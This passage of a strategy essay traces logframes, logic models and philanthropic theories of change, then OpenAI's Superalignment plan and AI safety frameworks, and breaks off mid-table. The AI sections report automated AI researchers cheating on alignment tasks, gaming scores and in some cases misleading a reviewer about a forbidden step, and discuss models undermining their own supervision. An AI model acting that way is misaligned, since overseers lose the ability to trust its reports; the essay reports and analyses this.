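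A theory of success is a claim about how the ways produce the ends, so it is not an element in the same sense as ends, ways and means, which a planner can list. In the formula from the previous section, R = f(W, M, C), it is a claim about f. It depends on the other terms because nobody can explain why an action should work without naming the action and the result. The diagnosis does add a separate element, because it describes the circumstances, which ends, ways and means leave out. It may also show that the planner has chosen the wrong end.

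The newer methods are most likely to neglect the means. Meiser's three theories have no fixed place for them. Kennan's telegram contained a diagnosis and most of a theory of success but no budget, and Western Europe received its aid only after Congress had voted the money. If the council works out why a fence would save lives but then finds it can pay for only half of one, it still needs Lykke's comparison of ways with means, because half a fence might just move the children to the open end of the bend.

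## 1969 to 2026: logic models and theories of change in philanthropy

Aid agencies wrote claims about cause and effect into their plans decades before military writers asked for a theory of success. In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) asked a team of consultants to examine how it evaluated its projects. *The Logical Framework* (Practical Concepts Incorporated, 1979) lists the three problems they found. Projects had many objectives that were not clearly connected to the staff's work. Managers justified projects by their ultimate benefits but would not take responsibility for those benefits, because too much was outside their control. Evaluators had no agreed targets, so they relied on their own ideas of a good project, and their reports mostly caused arguments.

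### The logical framework

The consultants proposed the logical framework, or logframe, a table with four rows and four columns. The rows run from inputs at the bottom through outputs and purpose to a goal at the top. For each row, the planner writes a measure of success, a source for that measure, and the assumptions, which are conditions the project needs but cannot control. The manual includes a partly completed logframe for a rice project.

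| Level | What the project intends | Assumptions needed to reach the next level up |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Farm income rises | |
| Purpose | Rice production rises | Prices stay stable, and transport and storage are adequate |
| Outputs | A system for distributing seed and fertiliser, trained farmers, a credit system | Farmers use the fertiliser where it is needed, and enough rain falls |
| Inputs | Build stores, train staff, recruit farmers, hire a credit specialist | Farmers are open to new methods, and fertiliser prices stay stable |

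Each row is an if-then claim about the row above it. If the project trains the farmers and sets up the seed and credit systems, and if enough rain falls, then production will rise. The manual's most useful advice is to word assumptions precisely. For example, it replaces "rainfall supply adequate" with the claim that ten inches will fall between May and October each year, which anyone can check with a rain gauge.

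The logframe also limits a manager's responsibility. Managers must produce the outputs or explain why they failed, but they only have to do what a reasonable person would do to achieve the purpose, because the link from outputs to purpose is much less certain. Lykke's model sets no such limit. In the town, the council could fairly blame the instructors if the children did not learn to swim, but not if a good swimmer drowned.

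USAID used the logframe in 30 country programmes in 1970 and 1971, and Canada's aid agency adopted it worldwide in 1975. According to Gasper's *Logical Frameworks* (2000), nearly all aid agencies used it by then, and most made it compulsory. USAID's *The Logical Framework* (2012) still called it "a critical tool" for designing projects.

### Weiss and the fifteen steps

Carol Weiss, who taught evaluation at Harvard, thought that evaluators of American anti-poverty programmes had measured results without studying the reasoning behind the programmes. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), she proposed that evaluators write down a programme's theory of change step by step and find out where it fails.

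Weiss's example is a job-training scheme that teaches disadvantaged young people work habits and a trade. Its organisers expect the trainees to get jobs, and Weiss breaks this expectation into fifteen steps. Among other things, young people must hear of the scheme, sign up, attend regularly and learn what the trainers teach. Then suitable jobs must exist nearby, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay in their jobs.

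The length of the chain matters because losses at each step compound. If each step kept nine out of ten trainees, only about 21 in 100 would get through all fifteen. Weiss reports that even the best schemes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. One in San Diego won praise because, after two years, about 6 per cent more of its participants had jobs than members of a comparison group. Some of that gain later faded.

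Setting out a theory step by step also makes rival explanations easier to see. For example, young people may lack work because there are few jobs with decent prospects, in which case better training will not help much. Like Rumelt's diagnosis, considering these explanations helps identify the problem, but for a programme that already exists.

She conceded that the method would be hard to use. Practitioners often work by intuition and dislike taking their ideas apart, colleagues may discover that they disagree, and publishing assumptions exposes a programme to political attack. Theories may also be too loose to test. Five years later, Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, reviewed six such evaluations. Some had identified unnecessary parts of a programme, but the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the theory.

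### The logic model, column by column

American foundations popularized a simpler chart. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) sets out five columns, read from left to right. It illustrates them with a family trip from South Carolina to Iowa, in which the plane tickets are outputs, an enjoyable holiday is the outcome, and good family relations are the impact.

A programme that gives out bed nets against malaria is a more typical use. The insecticide-treated nets protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The figures below are invented and describe a district of 100,000 people.

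| Column | What it holds | Bed nets | Lykke's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, people and other resources | £250,000, 50,000 nets, 100 health workers | Means |
| Activities | What the programme does with them | Visit every home, hand out nets, show families how to hang them | Ways |
| Outputs | The direct products of the activities | 50,000 nets delivered | None |
| Outcomes | Changes in the people served, within one to six years | 80 per cent of young children sleep under a net | Ends |
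| Impact | Wider change, within about seven to ten years | Far less malaria in the district | Policy |

In a logic model, inputs, activities and outcomes closely match means, ways and ends. The older logframe matches less well because its bottom row combines resources and activities, merging means with ways. Impact is the larger goal that outcomes serve, roughly as ending the drownings was the goal of teaching every child to swim. The logic model is still in use, and Rosov Consulting's *Introduction to Logic Models* (2026) teaches its first four columns.

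The arrows between the columns stand for claims that one thing leads to another, but whoever draws the chart doesn't have to explain why. A theory of change gives that explanation. Brest (2010), in *The Power of Theories of Change*, calls the logic model an organisation's plan for achieving impact and the theory of change the empirical basis for that plan. Evaluators often blur the distinction, and the Kellogg guide notes that many use "logic model" and "program theory" interchangeably. A theory of change for the nets would add a reason, an assumption and an indicator to each arrow.

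| Link | Why it should hold | Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits put nets in homes | Workers have a list of every home | The list is complete, and nobody steals the nets | Nets counted in a sample of homes |
| Nets in homes lead children to sleep under them | Parents want to protect their children | Families do not sell the nets or find them too hot | Children found under a net on unannounced night visits |
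| Sleeping under nets prevents malaria | The net keeps mosquitoes off and kills some | The mosquitoes bite mostly indoors at night, and the insecticide still works | Blood tests, compared with a district that has no nets |

A programme does not have to test every row. Weiss noted that evaluators of stop-smoking programmes count only the people who quit, because medical researchers have already shown that quitting improves health. If earlier trials have established the last link for nets of this type, the district can spend its evaluation money on measuring how many children sleep under them.

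### What each model leaves out

Suppose that after a year only 40 per cent of young children sleep under a net. A planner who has written down only ends, ways and means knows that the programme has missed its end, but not whether the nets never arrived or families left them in their wrappers. A logic model's output column records how many nets workers delivered. If they delivered only 20,000, the problem is delivery, and a manager who counts the nets each week can find it within a month. If they delivered all 50,000, the manager should ask parents why they aren't using them.

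Suppose instead that the budget is halved before the programme starts. The planner writes £125,000 under inputs and 25,000 nets under outputs. Every arrow still looks sound, since the money buys nets, the workers hand them out and children sleep under them. He can fill in every column without asking whether half as many nets can still protect 80 per cent of the children. On Lykke's stool the shortage is obvious, because the leg for means is now shorter than the leg for ends.

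The logframe partly avoids this fault. The manual tells users to enter, beside the outputs, the quantity "necessary and sufficient to achieve purpose", which a plain five-column chart doesn't require. A careful user would therefore notice that 25,000 nets are too few.

Weiss found the same gap at a larger scale. The first assumption she identified behind the community programmes of the 1990s was that about half a million dollars a year could make a significant difference to a poor neighbourhood, although the War on Poverty, the federal campaign of the 1960s, had spent far more. Ferris would have called this aspirational risk. Weiss could only add it to her list of hypotheses, because a theory of change does not separate the question of whether the budget is large enough for the aim from its other assumptions.

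Neither model helps much with choosing between nets and, for example, spraying houses. The 1979 manual assumes that somebody has already picked the project as the most cost-effective option.

### Forms to complete

The manual warned that the logframe "is not just a form to be completed", but many agencies treated it as one. Gasper, who taught development studies in The Hague, quotes a 1987 review of USAID's experience, which found that people "dwell on how to fill in the boxes rather than on the linkages themselves". Britain's aid ministry adopted the logframe in 1986, and eight years later one of its officials described it as a set of boxes that staff filled in, usually at the last minute, to secure funding. Gasper uses the term "lock-frame" for a matrix that nobody updates after the project begins.

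He also gives an example from the British ministry of an objective that mixes all the levels, "to send three fisheries experts to country X to promote fishery development". The experts are inputs, their work is an activity, and better fishing is the purpose. A project with that objective could claim success when the experts arrived, even if fishing never improved.

Meiser and Cavanaugh later made almost the same criticism of Lykke's formula. But the logframe already had the boxes for causal links and assumptions that critics of the formula wanted to add, and officials still filled it with phrases that sounded relevant. That record supports the worry that "theory of success" will become another empty heading, especially if officers fill it in only after they have chosen the plan.

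The German aid agency GTZ tried to improve how people filled in the logframe instead of changing the form itself. Around 1980 it developed a method in which the people concerned first meet to map the problem and its causes, then turn the map into objectives, compare alternatives, and fill in the matrix last. GTZ's own reviews found that planning often improved, with clearer objectives and more openness. They also found that staff frequently skipped the analysis of who was involved, that the workshops became rituals, and that the matrices were treated as fixed plans. The German record supports the argument, made by the logframe's defenders from the start, that something is better than nothing, but GTZ's method took a good deal of training and time.

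Charities in rich countries went through a similar cycle. Forti (2012), in *Six Theory of Change Pitfalls to Avoid*, cites a 2010 survey in which half of American nonprofits reported having a theory of change, and warns that drawing boxes and lines does not guarantee better decisions. A decade after Weiss, Rogers found in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that programme theory was common but often used simplistically.

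### Strategic philanthropy and its critics

In his 2010 essay, Paul Brest, who then ran the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian funder, defended strategic philanthropy, in which funders and the groups they support have clear goals, strategies based on sound theories of change, and ways to measure progress. The critics he answered had different objections. The Indian social entrepreneur Sheela Patel complained that funders imposed logic models and expected complete solutions within two years. The adviser Sean Stannard-Stockton thought that a theory of change suits a static world, and that funders should build strong organisations because the next problem will differ from the last. William Schambra, a conservative, and Bill Somerville, a progressive, would trust local leaders without asking for theories or formal evaluations.

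Brest replied that funders usually cannot measure impact for years and need some reason to be patient, which a plausible theory gives them. He wanted the standard of proof to rise with time. KIPP, a network of American charter schools, began in the mid-1990s with two teachers' ideas and anecdotes of success. A 2005 evaluation compared its pupils with similar children elsewhere, and a randomised trial followed. Brest also cited a study that Congress funded in 1997, which strongly indicated that teaching only abstinence did not prevent teenage pregnancy.

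His answer works against Schambra and Somerville, who offer no way to discover that a trusted leader is failing, but it works less well against Patel, whose complaint was about power. A charity that depends on one funder for half its income will probably accept the funder's theory even if it disagrees.

John Kania, Mark Kramer and Patty Russell, who had advised many foundations on strategy, criticised the logic model itself in *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2014). They used the distinction among simple, complicated and complex problems that Carr later applied to great-power competition, and classed improving a population's health as complex. For complex problems they recommended an "emergent" strategy, in which a funder keeps a clear aim but works out the method with other organisations and changes it as opportunities appear.

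The article's main case is the Rockefeller Foundation, which in 2008 began spending $42 million to attract private money into investments that also help poor people. Over four years, investors put $6 billion into such projects, and the article ties three-quarters of the growth to the foundation. Rockefeller had no initial logic model, but a strategic framework from a 2008 meeting of the field's leaders guided the work, so the foundation had a strategy of some kind. The stated aim was to improve poor people's lives, while the results the article lists are sums invested and governments influenced. A logic model would put those results in its middle columns, before any effects on poor people's lives.

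Replies to the article were fairly friendly. Katherine Fulton of the Monitor Institute, a consultancy, called its argument overdue but thought it only hinted at how foundations could carry it out. Peter Frumkin objected that it had created a straw man, a strategy that slowly works through its causal model and ignores events. His objection is stronger as a defense of the theory, since Brest had already advised funders of political campaigns to let them experiment with different theories of change, than of the practice, given Gasper's report of matrices that nobody updated. Kania, Kramer and Russell had also conceded a lot in the article. They kept clear goals, research and a starting hypothesis, and accepted the usual tools for simple and complicated problems, which receive the vast majority of philanthropic money. In their answer to the replies, they found that most respondents agreed with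 how they had framed the problem.

Kramer went much further ten years later, when he and Phillips argued in *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong* (2024) that decades of more sophisticated giving had not improved American society at a national level. They proposed "empowerment philanthropy" to help people find their own solutions and to strengthen democracy. According to a reply by foundation executives Jodi Nelson and Fay Twersky, this approach includes unconditional cash payments and voter mobilisation.

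In Lykke's terms, part of this criticism is that ends and means are out of balance. Kramer and Phillips accepted that strategic philanthropy had led to better outcomes, but judged the improvements too small to create "an equitable and sustainable society". No foundation has enough money to achieve an end that large. A funder can respond by choosing a smaller end that it can afford, or by trying to influence governments, which have far more money.

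Nelson and Twersky, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, said that they knew of no foundation that thinks it replaces government, and that many foundations try to unlock public funds. They added that charitable funders had paid for early work on cash payments, so the proposed alternative came partly from strategic philanthropy. Twersky was not defending rigid planning. Christine Letts recalled that Twersky had warned foundations in 2014 against a false certainty that fills their work with rules.

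Ruth Levine, a former grantmaker, replied in *Friday Notes, May 31, 2024* (Levine 2024) that the term "strategic philanthropy" is too loose to be useful, and mocked the inference that strategic philanthropy must have failed because big social problems remain. The inference has the same weakness as Cavanaugh's from America's lost wars. A country can be worse off than it was in 1999 and still better off than it would have been without the grants. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), which studies foundations, added that Kramer had helped to write four successive approaches whose principles often conflict. That is a reason for him to be humble, but it doesn't make his latest approach wrong.

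### Mosquitoes and lobbyists

Logic models, like Lykke's model, leave out the opponent, but this matters little for a bed-net programme. Some mosquito populations have become resistant to the insecticide, and a good theory of change accounts for this in its assumptions. But mosquitoes don't study the programme and look for a way round it, so a method that worked in one district last year will probably work in a neighbouring district this year. Brest makes a similar point about schools, whose next intake of pupils will be much like the last.

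Treating other funders as rivals can do damage. In a response to Brest's 2015 essay *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents*, one contributor to the Stanford Social Innovation Review blamed business writers who had urged foundations to seek a "unique positioning", as if they were companies competing for customers. For example, two charities that hand out nets in the same country should share their maps, or some villages will get two sets and others none.

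Advocacy is different. Suppose the charity also wants parliament to abolish the import duty on nets, which protects a few local manufacturers.

| Column | The campaign against the duty |
|---|---|
| Inputs | £50,000 and two staff |
| Activities | Meet legislators and brief journalists |
| Outputs | 80 meetings, 30 articles |
| Outcomes | 60 of 100 legislators promise to vote for abolition |
| Impact | Cheaper nets and less malaria |

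In January the staff write down the assumption that no industry group will oppose the bill, which is true then because the manufacturers have not noticed the campaign. By March the newspapers have reported the 60 promises, so the manufacturers know which legislators to visit, and they threaten to close factories in those legislators' districts. The plan looks best that month, which is also when it begins to fail, as with the army's food convoys. By the vote in May, 20 of the 60 legislators have changed their minds.

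A logframe would list this assumption in the same column as the rainfall in the rice project. Unlike the rain, though, the manufacturers acted because the campaign was succeeding, so an assumption about an opponent needs checking most when the other indicators look best.

Brest recognised part of this problem. He thought that California Forward, a group that seeks to reform the state's government, needed one theory of how a reform would improve government and another of how to get it adopted, including whose decisions the group had to influence. He also wanted such groups to have wide freedom to change course because the political environment can shift suddenly, as when an administration changes. Such a shift is still closer to a change in circumstances than to a move by an opponent.

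Nonprofit Quarterly's *Helping Movements Meet the Moment* recounts that the California Endowment, a health foundation, began a ten-year programme with an elaborate theory of change but soon discarded the theory to listen to local people. A decade later, the foundation and its partners had won health care for undocumented Californians and changes to school discipline. The article also describes conservative donors who backed the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, for years because they expected it could eventually help remove abortion rights. Funders who supported abortion rights and measured only their own grants and clinics could have met every target while those donors were changing who sat on the courts.

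## 2023 to 2024: OpenAI's Superalignment plan as ends, ways and means

In July 2023 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published a plan for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The plan, a single web page titled *Introducing Superalignment*, sets an objective with a deadline, describes a method and commits a share of the company's resources. OpenAI did not use the terms ends, ways and means, so the sorting below is a reconstruction.

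The plan began from OpenAI's diagnosis that its existing alignment methods would fail on superintelligence, its word for AI systems far more capable than humans. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend. Companies had relied on methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and OpenAI expected that people could not reliably supervise a superintelligent system. It thought such systems could arrive before 2030 and could even lead to human extinction.

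| Element | The plan | What OpenAI left open |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years | What evidence would count as a solution |
| Ways | Build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it at large scale to align more capable systems | When the researcher had to be ready |
| Means | A new team, and 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, over four years | When the computing power would arrive, and who would release it |

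OpenAI used the words "our goal" for both building the automated researcher and solving superintelligence alignment within four years. The first is a way to the second, but building the researcher would not in itself align a superintelligence. OpenAI defined the end fairly strictly, adding in a footnote that a solution must include evidence that convinces other experts. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

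OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its computing power was less generous than it sounds, because it covered only what the company had secured "to date". If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2 per cent of the total.

### Aligning the first automated researcher

The plan required OpenAI to align the first automated researcher before trusting it with anything harder. OpenAI listed three steps:

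1. Train it with a signal that works on tasks people find hard to judge, by having AI systems help to evaluate other AI systems. The team would also study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
2. Validate the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the checks catch them, much as a factory might plant faulty parts to test its inspectors.

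After that, OpenAI would use "vast amounts of compute" to multiply the researcher's efforts. This is most of a theory of success, because people need to align only a system about as capable as themselves, and that system then does the work they could not do. OpenAI also named assumptions that might fail, including that models would remain unable to detect and undermine their own supervision.

### Ten months

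The team published one notable result in December 2023, on getting a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. By then Sutskever had stopped working at OpenAI. As a board member he had voted in November to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he did not come back to work after Altman returned. He formally left in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and explained why two days later. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He also wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", meaning computing power.

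OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved them to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. They said it drew on the company's ordinary budget, which managers reset each quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

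These sources were anonymous, and several probably sympathised with the team. But Leike complained about computing power under his own name, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed only about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share of computing power at around 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

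Whether that figure meant a broken promise depends on how the 20 per cent is calculated. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to do this, and suggested three possibilities. The table gives each as a percentage of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, with the last row filled in so that it adds up to 20.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
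|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 per cent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

A team that received 2 per cent of the computing power in its first year was far short if OpenAI owed it 20 per cent, or even 5 per cent, that year, but on schedule if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the total in the fourth year. Under the second interpretation, nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise, and the team could not have planned a large experiment for 2024.

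The purpose of the promise also changed. In July 2024 five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment, which they described as 20 per cent for "research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would do so over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then wrote that the 20 per cent was for safety efforts "across the entire company" (post reproduced by NDTV, 2024).

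He was right that the original promise was not for one team, since OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and had described its work on making current products safer as separate and additional. Altman's wording would let the company count both, so it could meet the revised promise without giving any more chips to aligning superintelligence.

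### The three risks

Ferris's three mismatches all fit the case, though only one is easy to see. Kahn's sources described menu risk, the mismatch between ways and means. The team had chosen a method that needed a great deal of computing power, which it could not get. A planner using Lykke's stool would easily see this by measuring the means as the computing power the team received, but would have found nothing wrong in April 2024 by measuring them as what OpenAI had promised.

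Nobody could measure the aspirational risk, which lies between ends and means. OpenAI did not estimate how much computing power the problem would take, and nobody could have, because the problem was unsolved. The 20 per cent figure was roughly what the company said it was willing to give up, and it might have been ten times too much or far too little. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and accepted that it might fail.

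The largest doubt was about design risk, whether the way suited the end. People can still check much of what a human-level researcher does, and many copies working at once could produce years of research in weeks. But a hidden fault in the first automated researcher could carry over into every system it helped to align, and that researcher would also be helping to design the checks meant to find such faults. The opponent in the food convoy example was an insurgent band outside the plan, but here it would be the plan's own method if OpenAI's assumption about supervision failed. More chips would not remove that danger, and a planner can write "automated alignment researcher" under ways without considering it.

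### Who controlled the means

The shortage arose because the people responsible for the objective did not control the resources, a cause that none of the three risks describes. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. They also thought only Sutskever had enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's share, so the team lost part of its means when he lost his influence.

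Suppose a leisure company owned the town's pool and had promised the council three mornings a week, but set a new timetable every quarter. The council's planner could still list "the pool, three mornings a week" under means, and his strategy would count as balanced in Lykke's model. Nothing in the model would prompt him to ask what happens when a swimming club offers to pay for the same mornings. This may be because a colonel usually plans with units that an order has assigned to him. A logframe would have suited the council slightly better, because its planner could have listed the company's goodwill as an assumption.

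A defender of the model could reasonably say that resources are not yet means if somebody else can withdraw them, but that definition would exclude most budgets. OpenAI could have dealt with the problem more simply by publishing the share of computing power due each quarter and naming the manager responsible for delivering it.

What OpenAI did afterwards can be defended. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that the company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them separate, though he thinks critics have good reason for doubt. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they wanted close testing of the models then under development, with "harmony of safety and capabilities". Researchers who work beside the people building a model may find it easier to get chips, and their methods are more likely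 to end up in the product. The drawback is that no team remains responsible for the four-year objective. Testing current models is also a different way from the one in the original plan, and it mostly serves a nearer end.

### Automated alignment research in 2026

Work on automating alignment research continued after the team ended. In April 2026, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, took up the same problem as the December 2023 paper. A weak model teaches a stronger one, standing in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. The result is scored 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude, sharing their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

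The best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding, but it produced no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some of the copies cheated, including one that found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

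Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the safety researchers Fortune (2024) listed as having left OpenAI, co-wrote *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). He and his colleagues tested teams of five automated researchers on ten faults that already had benchmarks, such as deception and flattery. The teams closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a small model's score and a perfect one. They beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted any. The comparison favours the machines, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people could not revise their ideas, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

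Another of their experiments comes closer to the 2023 plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet was optimising for that audit, and the difference in ability between the two models was tiny compared with the one OpenAI had worried about.

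It is harder to know whether people can trust such work. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the AI researcher reran an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. The final reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had done the research, so the count may miss cheating that the model doesn't recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also cite a 2026 paper by Bowkis and others, who argue that automated researchers are dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement would let errors pass.

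The August study gave each attempt about half an hour on one chip, so research on measurable faults needs far less than a fifth of a large company's computing power. Harder faults may need far longer runs. Anthropic suggested in April that because ideas will be plentiful, the bottleneck could become evaluation, meaning confidence that an experiment's results are sound. If so, OpenAI's 2023 list of means left out the scarcest resource.

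OpenAI still pursues a version of the plan's way. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what needs doing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The announcement came a day after the company acknowledged another incident of "misalignment", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

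OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for solving the alignment problem. Unlike the automated researcher planned in 2023, this one is meant to advance deep learning, the technique behind OpenAI's models, as well as alignment. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. The 2023 pledge at least reserved some computing power for alignment. An equivalent pledge now would have to reserve some of the automated researchers' time for alignment and specify who could reassign it.

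## 2024 to 2026: AI companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI did not say in its Superalignment plan what it would do if its models became dangerous before the researchers had finished. It addressed that question later in 2023 in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had published the first document of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. These documents are called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

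### How a framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' frameworks by a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes much the same procedure in each:

1. The company names a capability that could cause great harm, such as helping amateurs to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, a level of that capability at which its existing precautions would no longer be enough.
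3. It tests its models during training and before and after release, trying to draw out everything they can do.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops developing or releasing the model until they are.

These steps fit under Lykke's headings, though each heading leaves something out.

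| Element | In a safety framework | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Keep the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acceptably low | How much risk is acceptable |
| Ways | Test for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards at each threshold, stop if they are not ready | How to build safeguards that nobody has built yet |
| Means | Testers, security staff, filtering systems, computing power | How much of each, and who guarantees it |

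The last row has the least detail. Anthropic's policy makes one senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring the work gets "sufficient resources", but doesn't specify an amount. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staff or investment. Given the Superalignment team's experience with its 20 per cent, such a promise would be worth having, provided Anthropic also said who had to deliver it.

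On their own, the rules are more like limits on a strategy than a strategy. Just as the town council wanted to end the drownings but keep the river open to bathers, an AI company wants to build and sell more capable models without causing a catastrophe. A framework is nearly enough when the safeguards are already understood, because staff only have to build them in time, but when nobody knows how to build them, it offers only an instruction to stop.

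### Anthropic grades its own theory

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the announcement, it explained how it had hoped the old version would reduce risk, which it called a "theory of change", and judged how each part had turned out (Anthropic, 2026).

| What Anthropic had hoped | Its verdict |
|---|---|
| Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and so build them faster | Worked |
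| Other companies would adopt similar policies | Worked, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind following within months |
| Reaching a threshold would help persuade companies and governments that the danger was real | Mostly failed |
| Governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone | Has not happened so far |

Few of the strategies in the earlier sections come with an assessment like this. But Anthropic was assessing its own work, and the conclusion about other companies rests mainly on timing. The evidence for the first row is better. Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, describes in his personal account *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how the policy got many departments to cooperate on stopping users from tricking the models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. He doubts that they would have done it otherwise, but he is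 unsure whether the goal was worth all the effort it received.

The third row failed because the thresholds were blurry. By May 2025 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, and it switched on its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. But passing quick tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Anthropic could act on the threshold out of caution, but it could not use it to persuade anybody outside the company.

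### Which element moved in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that, at the next thresholds, Anthropic would protect its models from foreign state-backed thieves. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. Ferris would have called this aspirational risk, because the end far exceeded the means.

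The old policy's answer was to pause. Anthropic rejected this, arguing that its rivals would carry on and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Instead it changed the ends. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the whole industry should achieve from what Anthropic itself plans to do. The two differ most at the threshold for automated research, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

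| Concern | Recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | A strong argument that even well-resourced thieves would gain little | Complete ambitious research projects on security |
| Insiders | A strong argument that even the chief executive could not get round the rules | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs |
| The model's own aims | A strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself | Assess the model's behaviour, and test whether the assessments work |
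| Who judges | Ultimately, third parties with authority over every developer | Anthropic, with at least one outside expert reviewing its report |

The middle column mostly lists results and the right-hand column mostly lists activities, so Anthropic could complete its own plan without achieving the results. Anthropic acknowledges this and says it cannot commit to the industry column on its own.

Anthropic also changed the ways it pursues its goals. A Frontier Safety Roadmap now lists public goals, which the company grades itself against but does not treat as binding. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are, what protections they have, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Its means stayed roughly the same. Anthropic thus applied the textbook remedy of reducing ends to fit means, and Karnofsky describes doing so deliberately.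 For each goal, he asked who would have to help and whether they thought it was achievable. He believes that staff work harder towards a goal they can reach. Preparing for the old goals had felt to him like a choice between long shots and slow, ordinary improvements.

He may be right about the staff. But a company does not reduce the risk from a powerful model by choosing a goal within its means. A strategy can be balanced in Lykke's sense even if its ends, ways and means are all inadequate to that risk.

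Version 3.0 still requires a delay in two situations, and both depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
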